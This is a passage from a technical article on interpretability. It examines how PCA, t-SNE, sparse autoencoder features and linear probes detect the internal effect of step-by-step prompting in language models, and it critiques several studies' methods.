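$$(4,1),\quad (4,1),\quad (4,-1),\quad (4,-1).$$

The phrase adds 4 to the first number for every question, and it moves the second number up or down by 1 depending on the question. The mean change is $(4,0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0,1)$ twice and $(0,-1)$ twice, so PC1 points along the second number, at right angles to the shared effect.

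The same thing happens in general. Write each difference as $d_i = v + e_i$, where the $e_i$ are the deviations for particular questions and average to zero. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) notes that centring amounts to subtracting the mean's product with itself from the uncentred matrix. Here that gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top - v v^\top = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

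and $v$ has disappeared. What PCA now finds is how the effect of the phrase varies most between questions. Im and Li describe the extreme case. If every pair differs by exactly the same vector, which would be an ideal signature, the centred differences are all zero and PC1 is undefined. Taking the plain mean recovers the vector exactly.

Zou and colleagues deal with this by reversing every other pair, so that they sometimes subtract the reference state from the experimental one and sometimes the other way round. If we reverse the first and third differences above, we get

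$$(-4,-1),\quad (4,1),\quad (-4,1),\quad (4,-1).$$

The mean is now zero, so centring removes nothing. The variance is 16 along the first number and 1 along the second, so PC1 recovers the shared effect.

Reversing pairs at random also preserves the shared effect if about half of them end up reversed. With only five pairs, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all end up in the same order, which would remove the effect. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this risk by reversing exactly half of its pairs, though they contrast fast and slow chains of thought rather than two prompts. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, has an option called Center PCA that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. Each difference $d$ then enters once as $d/2$ and once as $-d/2$, so the mean is exactly zero. Its other option, Diff PCA, uses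 the plain differences, so the shared effect would vanish if the PCA routine centres them.

Not every study makes clear which version it used. In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) looked for a direction that distinguishes successful from unsuccessful reasoning. Their formula applies PCA to plain differences, and they expect PC1 to approximate the direction that best distinguishes the two. That expectation is reasonable for pooled states if the contrast is large, but it is mistaken for plain differences unless the software reverses some pairs or skips the centring.

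Even with reversed pairs, PC1 will be close to $v$ only if the shared effect is large compared with the variation between questions. In the example, if the second number moved by 5 instead of 1, its variance would be 25, compared with 16 for the shared effect, and PC1 would follow the variation between questions. Zou and colleagues warn that a small fraction of their runs may score far below the average. They attribute this to PC1 capturing superficial features of the random sample.

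The difference in means has none of these difficulties. Im and Li proved that it is the single vector that minimises the average squared error in moving from one state of each pair to the other. They also tested each method by adding its vector to the hidden states of Llama-7B-Chat. The model chose the intended answer about 75% of the time with the difference in means, and 53% with PCA on differences or on pooled states, averaged over seven sets of two-choice questions. That gap may overstate PCA's weakness, because their version of PCA on differences doesn't reverse any pairs.

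PCA also does not determine the sign of a component, since $u_1$ and $-u_1$ fit the data equally well. Researchers have to use the labels to decide which end corresponds to step-by-step prompts. *EasySteer*, for example, compares the two groups' average positions along the direction and reverses the direction if necessary.

### How t-SNE and UMAP differ

PCA projects hidden states onto fewer dimensions, which can shrink the distance between two states but never increase it. Two states that are separated on the plot are therefore separated in the original space, but two that overlap on the plot may also be far apart. t-SNE and UMAP, two other popular methods, can increase distances as well as shrink them, because they distort the space to keep neighbours together. A straight line on one of their plots corresponds to no particular hyperplane among the hidden states. Researchers have still used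 these methods to compare kinds of reasoning, including in t-SNE plots of long and ordinary chains of thought and a UMAP plot of reasoning types.

For each point $i$, t-SNE turns distances into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

t-SNE then moves points on the page until their neighbour probabilities match those in the original space as closely as possible. A setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, determines the widths $\sigma_i$. UMAP builds a graph linking each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points to preserve those links.

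*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that the width of a gap on a t-SNE plot means little. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance between points leaves the plot unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of t-SNE's similarity formula both gain the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. For example, if the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 16 between points in different clusters, then points in different clusters are four times as far apart. Adding 1,000 to both squared distances makes the distances 31.6 and 31.9, which are practically equal, but t-SNE produces the same plot with the same gap.

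Bergam and colleagues proved that even a perfectly clustered t-SNE plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. Hidden states seem prone to this problem, because independent noise in thousands of coordinates adds a roughly equal amount to every squared distance. A wide gap in the plot is therefore no evidence of a large difference between two prompts, though the difference may still be real, since weakly clustered points can be linearly separable.

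At some settings, t-SNE shows clusters in data that has none. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional normal distribution, and at a perplexity of 2 the plot seemed to contain dramatic clusters. They also found that cluster sizes on a t-SNE plot mean nothing and that the distances between clusters may mean nothing.

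In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier evaluations that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging distances or how well labelled classes separate. They recommend methods such as PCA for the last two tasks. Here the labelled classes are the two prompts, so PCA is the better choice, even though it can miss the difference between them altogether.

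PCA and t-SNE also fail in opposite ways on extreme points. In PCA, a single state with a massive activation may take up a whole axis. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot place one point far from all the others, and in their experiments it often put distant outliers inside ordinary clusters.

### The phrase as an attention sink

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) includes PCA plots of prompts that contain "Let's think step by step". The paper is about attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention from later tokens, often without having any relevant meaning. They propose that models use sinks to "catch, tag, and release" tokens. A sink catches the attention of later tokens. Attention then copies part of the sink's vector into each of them, tagging them all with the same addition. The tagged tokens carry this addition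 up the residual stream, where later layers can use it.

To look for tags, they gave Phi-3 Medium a single prompt and collected the output of one attention head for every token. They ran PCA on these vectors, kept the top two or three components, and converted each token's coordinates into amounts of red, green and blue, so tokens with similar coordinates have similar colours. In layer 3, tokens that attended to one sink were red and tokens that attended to another were green. In layer 17, the tokens still formed matching groups, but the first sink's group was green and the second's was brown and yellow. The colours changed because each layer has its own components, so only the grouping can be compared between layers.

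Two further examples use the phrase "Let's think step by step" in prompts without worked examples. In the later layers, an attention sink forms on the phrase, and the plots suggest that tokens still carry tags from earlier layers. If the phrase comes after the question, it can tag the answer tokens but not the question tokens.

These clusters differ from the ones in a plot of two prompts. Each point here is a token, and all the tokens come from one prompt, so the plot makes no comparison with a direct prompt. The tokens group by the sink they attended to, which depends heavily on their position in the text. A prompt without the phrase can also contain sinks and clusters, as the prompt in the main experiment does. In a plot of two prompts, each point is a whole question under one instruction, read at the same token, and the clusters have to recur across hundreds of questions.

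The examples suggest how the phrase could produce a signature. If it regularly becomes a sink, and the tag is similar for every question, then the answer's tokens will all receive a similar vector, which will appear in the difference in means. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer model can use such a tag to average only the numbers after a separator token, so a tag can have a function. But they didn't compare the phrase with a neutral sentence in the same place, which might also become a sink.

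### What to report with a plot

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) is a good example of how to report a PCA plot. It names the layers (0, 12, 18 and 33) and states that the states were centred but each coordinate was not rescaled. At layer 12, it checks whether PC1 just follows vector length, and repeats the analysis after scaling every vector to length 1. It uses the two components only for visualisation and calculates no measure of clustering from them.

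Researchers who plot the phrase's effect should also report which token the activations come from, because the colours can mean different things for the last token of the prompt and a token of the answer. They should give the variance explained by each component separately, since 78% split between two topic axes and 99.7% on a single axis point to different possible problems. Recolouring the same points by topic or by final token takes a minute and often shows what the clusters represent.

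The plot should appear with a probe's accuracy on held-out questions, measured at the same layer and token. It helps to train two probes, one on the full hidden states and one on only the two plotted coordinates. In the three-number example, the probe on the plotted coordinates would score about 50% and a good probe on the full states more than 99.99%, so a reader would know that the prompts differ in a way the plot doesn't show.

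## What changes inside a model when it is told to think step by step?

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would train a linear probe to distinguish "Let's think step by step" from a neutral sentence of the same length and score it on new questions. The nearest result concerns prompt formatting. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) ran 1,000 questions from each of 31 tasks through LLaMA-2-7B in ten formats, which changed the prompt's appearance but not its meaning. A classifier was then given the top 100 principal components of the last layer's hidden state, taken just before the first generated token. It identified the correct format at least 98% of the time on every task, compared with 10% for guessing. The classifier used decision trees, so the result doesn't strictly show linear separability, but it is another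 reason to expect a linear probe to score well on the phrase.

Mehrafarin and Konstas ran questions from 25 tasks under two system instructions, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the answer. They could have trained a probe on this data to predict which instruction the model had received, but they trained theirs to predict whether a copied state would give a correct answer. Other researchers have compared prompts by different measures, which reveal more about how the prompts' effects differ.

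### The phrase on its own

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View*, isolated the phrase's effect more cleanly than most studies. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each question with and without an added instruction such as "let's think step by step", and recorded the activations at the prompt's last token in the last five layers. They subtracted one state from the other for 128 questions and kept the first principal component of the differences. They don't report how well this component separates the two prompts. It may not point along the phrase's shared effect, because their formula applies PCA to plain differences, and PCA can remove what those differences have in common.

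On GSM8K, Hu et al.'s model was probably writing out steps with or without the phrase. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 73.3% without it and 74.5% with it, whereas He et al. got only 24.5% from the similar Llama-3.1-8B when they told it to answer immediately. If so, a difference in hidden states between Hu et al.'s two prompts would reflect the added instruction rather than a change from answering to reasoning. Coin Flip, a set of puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, looks like a better test, because the phrase raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 68.9% to about 90%.

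Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared the phrase with "Don't think. Just feel.", one of the misleading sentences that Kojima and colleagues had tried. They gave both to Qwen-14B with GSM8K questions and measured attention rather than hidden states. Their measure, saliency, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight:

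$$I = \left| A \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} \right|.$$

Saliency is large where the model attends strongly and a small change in attention would noticeably affect its output. Yuan and colleagues calculated it at the step where the model writes its answer. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect responses, the correct ones had higher average saliency from the question to the added sentence, and from both to the reasoning. Their example responses show the same contrast between correct and incorrect answers whether the added sentence is "Let's think step by step" or "Don't think. Just feel.", so they don't show that saliency distinguishes the two prompts.

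They also found that, in successful responses, the flow of information from the question to the added phrase peaked in the early layers. By the middle of the model, the hidden states of the phrase's tokens probably contain much of the question, so any signature the phrase leaves in later tokens needn't be the same vector every time.

### Ranking features by how much the prompt changes them

He et al. provide the most detailed measurements, but their step-by-step prompt contains much more than the phrase, which Kojima et al. simply placed at the start of the answer. He et al. use a system message to tell the model that it is a logical reasoning assistant and should break the question into steps. They follow the question with the phrase, three numbered instructions (analyse the information, deduce intermediate conclusions, finalise the answer), and a required closing sentence that begins "Therefore,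 the answer is". Their direct prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant and ends with "Give me the answer directly without explanations." A difference in activations could come from the phrase or from any of the other changes.

For some models, the prompts differ in other ways too. With Qwen3, the step-by-step prompt switches the model's built-in thinking on and the direct prompt switches it off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which covers six models, reports that an ordinary step-by-step prompt can bring back visible reasoning even with the switch off. The wording and the switch are therefore separate influences, and the Qwen3 data cannot be used to distinguish their effects. With Gemma 3, the direct prompt in the paper's appendix ends in an end-of-text marker and the step-by-step prompt does not. A different last token is enough to make the states trivially separable. Both Llama prompts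 end in the same marker, which opens the assistant's turn, so the Llama results are the easiest to interpret.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the search for features goes as follows:

1. Run 1,000 GSM8K training questions under both prompts, and save the hidden state $h$ at layer 19 at the first generation step, before the model has written anything.
2. Convert each state into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with $z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$. Each number $z_k$ is the activation of one feature, and most of them are zero.
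3. Average each feature over the questions, separately for each prompt, to get $\mu_k(\text{step})$ and $\mu_k(\text{direct})$.
4. Calculate $\Delta z_k = \mu_k(\text{step}) - \mu_k(\text{direct})$ and keep the features with the largest absolute values.

Because of the absolute value, the list can include features that the step-by-step prompt weakens. He and colleagues then steered with the candidates one at a time and kept those that reliably helped. For Llama-3.1-8B this left a single feature, number 8629, which also had the highest rank. For Llama-3.3-70B it left feature 13709 at layer 50. They used five features for each Qwen3 model and ten for each Gemma 3 model. (They give the SAE for Qwen3-4B 26,624 features but list number 66,391 among the five, so one of those figures must be wrong.)

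The ranking splits the difference-in-means direction $v$ into parts. If $d_k$ is the direction for feature $k$, the SAE rebuilds a state as $\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k z_k d_k$. Averaging this under each prompt and subtracting cancels $b_{\text{dec}}$, so if the SAE rebuilds the states accurately,

$$v \approx \sum_k \Delta z_k\, d_k .$$

The features at the top of the list contribute most to the average difference, but they may not separate the prompts well. Suppose features A and B are always 0 with the direct prompt. With the step-by-step prompt, A is 10 on one question in ten and 0 on the rest, while B is 0.5 on every question. A ranks higher because its average rises by 1 and B's rises by 0.5. But B separates the prompts perfectly, while A is 0 under both prompts on nine questions out of ten.

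### An early peak and a weak correlation

Feature 8629 seems to activate more with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct prompt. On 200 GSM8K questions, He and colleagues recorded its highest activation within the first 20 steps of each response. The mean was 0.10 (SD 0.41) with the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 (SD 0.13) with the direct prompt. They call the correlation of 0.14 between prompt and activation a strong association, but the prompt explains only about 2% of the variance in activation. The p-value of 0.006 means only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

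A standard deviation four times the mean suggests that the feature is usually at or near zero even with the step-by-step prompt. For example, the numbers would fit a feature that reached about 1.8 in 11 of the 200 step-by-step responses and one of the 200 direct ones, and was zero in the rest. Labelling responses "step by step" when the feature was active and "direct" otherwise would then be correct for 210 of the 400 responses, or 52.5%. The full hidden state has 4,096 numbers and may still separate the prompts without error. When He and colleagues artificially added this feature, the model did reason in writing, so the feature can be effective for steering and still be a poor way to tell which prompt the model received.

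Within each prompt, the feature's activation was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct, with correlations of −0.02 for step-by-step responses and −0.06 for direct ones. He and colleagues conclude that the feature indicates that the model has entered a reasoning mode, not how well it reasons.

In both Llama models, the feature's average activation peaks early in the response and then falls quickly, and it is higher with the step-by-step prompt. The peak is higher and more concentrated in the 70-billion-parameter model.

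The early peak helps explain why averages over the whole response worked poorly in that study. For example, a feature might fire identically at the start of both responses, with activations that total 10 over the first few tokens and are zero afterwards. Its average would be 0.59 over Llama-3.1-8B's typical direct response of 17 tokens and 0.04 over a typical step-by-step response of 234 tokens, so it would look about 14 times stronger with the direct prompt. Averaging can therefore create a difference, or reverse a real one, purely because one response is longer.

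### Other requests to reason, and steps without calculation

If feature 8629 were specific to "Let's think step by step", other requests to reason would not affect it. He et al. tried three such requests on Llama-3.1-8B with GSM8K questions. They also tried a fake version of step-by-step reasoning, which they call pseudo-CoT. For this, they asked the model to restate the problem in steps, using words like "First" and "Next", without calculating anything, and then to give the answer directly.

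| Prompt | Main instruction | Asks for "Therefore, the answer is" | Activation of feature 8629 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Give me the answer directly without explanations. | no | low |
| Step by step | Let's think step by step, with three numbered steps | yes | higher |
| Think | Think carefully before answering. | yes | similar to step by step, or higher |
| Explain | Explain how you get the answer. | yes | similar to step by step, or higher |
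| Solve carefully | Solve the problem carefully. | yes | similar to step by step, or higher |
| Pseudo-CoT | Restate the problem in steps without calculating | no | below direct |

The evidence fits the explanation He and colleagues prefer, that the feature responds to requests for reasoning, however they are worded. "Solve the problem carefully" also activates the feature, though it shares no important word with "Let's think step by step". Pseudo-CoT asks for numbered or ordered steps and a detailed restatement but activates the feature least, so neither that layout nor a long response is enough to activate it.

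The third column of the table shows that the four prompts with high activation all ask for the same closing sentence. The two with low activation do not, and both tell the model to answer "directly". The feature could simply be responding to the request for a closing sentence, or to the absence of the word "directly". Adding that request to the direct prompt and removing it from the step-by-step prompt would settle whether the request explains the difference. The pseudo-CoT result is also less striking if the scale is the same as in the 200-question sample, where the direct prompt's mean was only 0.01, so a lower mean could differ from it only slightly.

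At most, this feature could indicate that a prompt asks for reasoning in general, not that it contains the words "Let's think step by step."

### Different features for different datasets

The features at the top of the ranking also depend on the questions. He and colleagues repeated the search with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and with a logical deduction task from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They compared the top 25 features from each dataset by Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 25 share $s$ features, this is $s/(50-s)$, which makes it possible to work out how many they share:

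| Datasets | Jaccard similarity | Features in common, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and BBH | 0.09 | 4 |
| GSM8K and GPQA | 0.11 | 5 |
| GPQA and BBH | 0.28 | 11 |

Four shared features is more than chance would produce, because random lists drawn from an SAE's tens of thousands of features would share almost none. But He and colleagues used the same prompt wording for every dataset, so features that encode only the wording should appear on all three lists. At most four can, since GSM8K and BBH have only four in common. Most of the top 25 must therefore depend on how the instruction combines with the kind of question.

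GPQA and the BBH task may share more features simply because both are multiple choice, while GSM8K asks for a number. How low an overlap of 0.09 is also hard to judge without knowing how much two random halves of GSM8K would overlap. Features near the bottom of a top 25 can easily drop off the list when the sample changes. If two halves of one dataset shared only 12 features, the 11 that GPQA and BBH share would be close to the most we could expect.

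A general signature could still exist despite the low overlap, because a probe could use the few features that the datasets share. With low overlap, though, a probe trained only on GSM8K can also use many other features that work for GSM8K but may be useless elsewhere. The full difference-in-means direction from GSM8K combines all of these features.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, also ranked SAE features by how much they change between prompts. Their step-by-step condition used three worked examples instead of the phrase, and they took activations from the final token at layer 2 of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. When they copied features from one condition to the other, they found that useful information was spread well beyond the top-ranked features. However, they trained a separate SAE for each condition. Feature 500 in one SAE has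 no particular connection to feature 500 in the other, so the difference between their activations is not meaningful. This makes their ranking weaker evidence than that of He and colleagues, who used one fixed SAE for both prompts.

### "Detailed" and "concise" in thinking models

In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a much tighter contrast. They studied two thinking models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which often interrupt their reasoning with words like "Wait". To each of 200 GSM8K problems they added either "Your response must include a detailed reasoning process" (Deep-Think) or the same sentence with "concise" in place of "detailed" (Quick-Think). The prompts differ in one word and end in the same token, so a difference in activations at the last token must come from context.

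In t-SNE plots of the last token's activations, the two prompts separate from about layer 8 of 28 in the DeepSeek model and layer 11 of 36 in the Qwen model, and mostly stay apart up to the final layer. Du and colleagues describe the separation as nearly linear, but t-SNE plots can't establish linear separability, and they report no probe accuracy.

Their next step is more informative. They averaged the difference between the paired states at each layer and decoded it with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer:

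$$p(v) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(v)\big).$$

Here LN is the final rescaling and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every token. The result shows which tokens the vector would favour if the model used it for its output. At layer 15 of the DeepSeek model and layer 22 of the Qwen model, the Deep-Think direction favoured words like "detailed" and "extensive", and the reverse direction favoured "concise" and "shorter". "Detailed" and "concise" could be copied from the prompt, but "extensive" and "shorter" don't occur in the added sentences, so by these layers the difference reflects meaning as well as wording. Du and colleagues then traced how much probability such words receive at each layer. They had picked the words from the decoded results, so a peak in the middle layers is less surprising.

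The direction also holds later in the response. Du and colleagues added "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to an ordinary prompt and read the hidden states just before the model wrote "Wait". In layers 8 to 15 of one model and 11 to 22 of the other, "Be detailed" moved the states towards the Deep-Think end and "Be concise" moved them the other way. Earlier layers showed no consistent trend. Because the new instructions reuse the two original adjectives, the result shows that the direction persists long into the response, but not that it generalises to new wording.

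Both prompts ask for reasoning and differ only in how much. The Deep-Think direction may therefore represent the length of reasoning, but it can't show what separates reasoning from an immediate answer. Separation in the middle layers also isn't unique to reasoning instructions. *StateSwap* (2026) instructed Qwen-2.5-7B either to support an answer option or to eliminate it, and made a PCA plot for every layer. The two instructions overlapped in the early layers, separated most clearly in the middle layers, and moved closer together again towards the end.

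### Counting active neurons

Yang and colleagues looked at the feed-forward networks instead of the residual stream, and counted a unit (a neuron) as active if its output was above zero. They compared prompts with four worked examples that included written steps with standard prompts, in six Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. Neither prompt relied on "Let's think step by step" alone, so their results concern chain-of-thought prompting in general. For each layer $l$ they averaged the number of active neurons over all generated tokens and took the difference:

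$$\Delta A^{(l)} = A^{(l)}_{\text{CoT}} - A^{(l)}_{\text{standard}} .$$

The largest differences were in the last third of the layers, and whether activity rose or fell depended on the task. Examples with written steps reduced the number of active neurons in the final layers on GSM8K and on Bamboogle, a set of trivia questions with open answers. They increased it on three tasks with a fixed list of possible answers: Coin Flip, sports questions and AQuA (algebra problems). Yang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that written steps narrow the model's search when any answer is possible and lead it to evaluate every option when there are only a few.

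In Llama-3.1-70B, the average number of active neurons across all layers fell from about 820,000 to 790,000 on AQuA, even though AQuA is one of the tasks where the later layers became more active. If both results hold for that model, the count in its earlier layers must have fallen by more than the count in its later layers rose.

*Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, tested 50 questions from each dataset and reported that examples with steps activate a broader set of neurons in the final layers. The later work, which used full test sets and a different selection of models, found this only for some tasks.

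The location of these differences doesn't contradict the middle-layer results of Du and colleagues, because they read the last token of the prompt, while Yang and colleagues averaged over the response. Yang and colleagues were therefore comparing neuron counts for a worked solution with counts for a short answer, and different words activate different numbers of neurons whatever the prompt. A count also doesn't show which neurons are active, so two prompts could activate entirely different neurons and have the same count. Even where the difference is large, the count would be an unreliable signature. A rule learned on GSM8K, that fewer active neurons in the final layers mean step-by-step prompting, would give the wrong answer on Coin Flip.

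## Is the signature about reasoning, or about wording, format and length?

Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe that identified without error which type of reasoning a problem required, but they argued that it had detected nothing about reasoning. The three types were deduction (working out what must follow from given premises), induction (generalising from observations) and abduction (finding the best explanation for the evidence). Every prompt contained the words "Think step by step", so the study doesn't compare step-by-step prompts with direct ones. The result is still relevant, because a probe trained on the phrase can also be accurate without detecting anything about reasoning.

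### A perfect score on three datasets

They took 250 problems from each of three datasets: logic questions about short passages (LogiQA 2.0) for deduction, science questions (ARC-Challenge) for induction, and questions about which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations (αNLI) for abduction. They put all 750 into one template, gave them to Qwen3-14B with its built-in thinking switched off, and saved the hidden state at the last input token in every layer. In five-fold cross-validation, probe accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32 of 40. A UMAP plot of the same layer showed three clean clusters.

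But each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so a probe could score 100% by recognising LogiQA's passages, ARC's scientific vocabulary and αNLI's pairs of observations. A second probe, trained to identify the dataset, also scored 100%, but it had to, because its labels were the same ones renamed. Cross-validation can't detect this flaw, because the test questions come from the same three datasets as the training questions.

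The datasets differ in their number of answer options, since αNLI has two and the others have four. That isn't the only difference, because a probe still told LogiQA and ARC apart almost perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, but this is probably an error. It should have scored about 67%, because two options always mean αNLI and four leave an even guess between the other two datasets.

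### Why the accuracy had to fall to chance

Sahoo and colleagues tested whether format explained the probes' 100% accuracy. They fitted a regression that predicted each hidden state from its dataset, number of options and response length, then subtracted the prediction from the state and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and they concluded that format accounts for the whole separation.

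The conclusion doesn't follow, because each type of reasoning had its own dataset. A regression on the dataset predicts roughly the average state for each dataset. Subtracting that prediction gives all three types of reasoning the same average, which leaves almost no difference for a linear probe to detect, whether or not the model represents reasoning types.

For strict linear separability, the proof takes one line. If a hyperplane puts every state in $A$ on one side and every state in $B$ on the other, the average states $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are on opposite sides too:

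$$w\cdot\mu_A + b > 0 > w\cdot\mu_B + b.$$

So two groups with equal averages are never strictly separable. *LEACE* (2023) proves a more general result that also covers imperfect probes. A linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess only if the group averages differ. This holds for every convex loss, including the one that logistic probes minimise. With such a loss, a linear predictor's expected loss on the real states is at least as high as it would be if each state were replaced by its group's average. If the averages are equal, the replaced states are all identical, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess.

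A linear boundary can separate two groups better than chance even when their averages are equal. Suppose group $A$ has the values −3, 1, 1 and 1, and group $B$ has 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both average zero, but a cut at zero classifies six of the eight values correctly. A logistic probe fitted to these values would not find that cut, because its best fit is a constant. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same distinction for ranking scores: some linear scores can remain informative, even though an optimally fitted logistic probe gives every state in its training data the same score.

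EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* shows that subtracting from the activations what an ordinary regression on the label predicts is, apart from a constant shift, the smallest change that removes all linear information about that label. With two groups of equal size, the subtraction moves each group towards the other by half the difference in their means. In the earlier example, where the direct prompt gave $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$ and the phrase added 1 to the first number, the direct and step-by-step states both become $(0.5,0)$ and $(4.5,4)$, so no method can separate the two prompts.

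Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients and so does not fully remove the difference in means. With 250 problems per dataset and a typical penalty of 1, about 0.4% of the original difference remains. We should expect their result of 33.5% from the method alone.

They acknowledge in their limitations that including the dataset may have removed real signal along with format, and they suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. That would be better, but it could still remove real signal. The number of options identifies αNLI exactly, so removing it would also equalise the averages of the abductive problems and the rest. Only the comparison between deduction and induction would remain informative. Their other suggestion, to look for different types of reasoning within one dataset, avoids this problem.

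EleutherAI also warns that this kind of subtraction can make a label easier for nonlinear methods to recover, because the amount subtracted depends on the label. The states may therefore still contain information about the type of reasoning even if a linear probe scores at chance.

### What the other tests add

Sahoo and colleagues also checked whether the model reasoned differently on the three datasets. They used the model's last-layer states to measure how similar each written solution was to a description of each type of reasoning. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, which they took as evidence that the model used largely the same strategy on all three. If the figure covers all 750 solutions, though, it is about five standard errors above chance, so the match is weak but unlikely to be luck. The researchers acknowledge that handwritten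 descriptions may miss subtler differences.

Their steering test used up to 15 problems the model had got wrong. They added the difference between two types' average states while the model generated a new answer, and 40.0% of the answers became correct. With 20 random directions of the same length, the average was 31.7%, and five did at least as well as the chosen direction. Their p-value formula adds one to both counts, so $p = 6/21 \approx 0.286$.

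With 15 problems, 40.0% is six correct answers, and the random directions averaged fewer than five. The chosen direction was no better than random ones by any usual standard, but the test was too small to distinguish a useless direction from a moderately useful one. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, so the chosen direction had to beat all 20 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

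*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* is still right that the original probe's 100% accuracy can't show that the model has separate deductive, inductive and abductive modes, because recognising the datasets would produce the same score. But its experiment can't establish whether the probe detected task format or reasoning mode, so the title overstates the result.

### What changes along with the phrase

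Experiments on "Let's think step by step" usually run the same questions under both prompts, so the questions can't reveal which prompt was used. But the prompts also introduce confounds, which are other differences that vary with the label. Some can separate the activations before the model writes anything, and others matter mainly once it has responded.

| What differs | How it could help a probe | A comparison that would expose it |
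|---|---|---|
| Wording | Only one prompt contains "step" | "Answer without thinking step by step" |
| An added instruction | A bare question contains none | "Answer in French" |
| Expected length | One response will be much longer | "Copy out the question five times, then answer" |
| Output format | Only one response has numbered steps or a set closing sentence | The same format requirements in both prompts |
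| Difficulty | The model may write steps mainly on hard questions | Reasoned and direct responses to the same questions |
| Correctness | Reasoned answers are more often right | Only questions answered correctly both ways |

A probe could often identify the prompt just by detecting whether the answer was correct. In He and colleagues' Llama experiment, 79.3% of the answers were correct with the step-by-step prompt and 24.5% with the direct prompt. A probe that labeled every correct response "step by step" and every wrong one "direct" would identify 79.3% of the step-by-step responses and 75.5% of the direct ones, an average of 77.4%, without detecting anything about reasoning.

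He et al. partly separated length and format from reasoning by using a prompt that asked for steps without calculation. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test with a linear probe on the full hidden state.

The best evidence on wording comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They used a common method to choose SAE features, taking the 100 whose activations differed most between reasoning text and other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, they had a language model write text without reasoning that activated the feature, and reword reasoning text so that it no longer did. No feature passed all their tests.

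That is strong evidence against assuming that a "reasoning feature" detects reasoning, although the method makes features likely to fail the test. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting words, and they used the language model to search for counterexamples. A feature that reacts to "therefore" may still help the model to reason, even if it is a poor detector of reasoning.

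They also offer a reason why SAEs might favour such words. In their simplified model, a hidden state during reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random combination of $m$ other directions that stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. An SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of activation. The cue loses only $\lambda/2$ from its coefficient $a$, however large $m$ is. The varying part is spread over many small coefficients, most of which the penalty sets to zero. If $\lambda$ is half of $b$, their bound on the share of the varying part's energy that survives is 48% for $m = 16$ and 1.4% for $m = 100$.

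A linear probe on the full hidden state has no such penalty, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly, but it does apply to features that researchers find by comparing two prompts. He et al. measured their features before the model had written anything, so the wording of the prompt could have influenced the ranking, but the wording of the response couldn't have.

### Is there a direction for following instructions?

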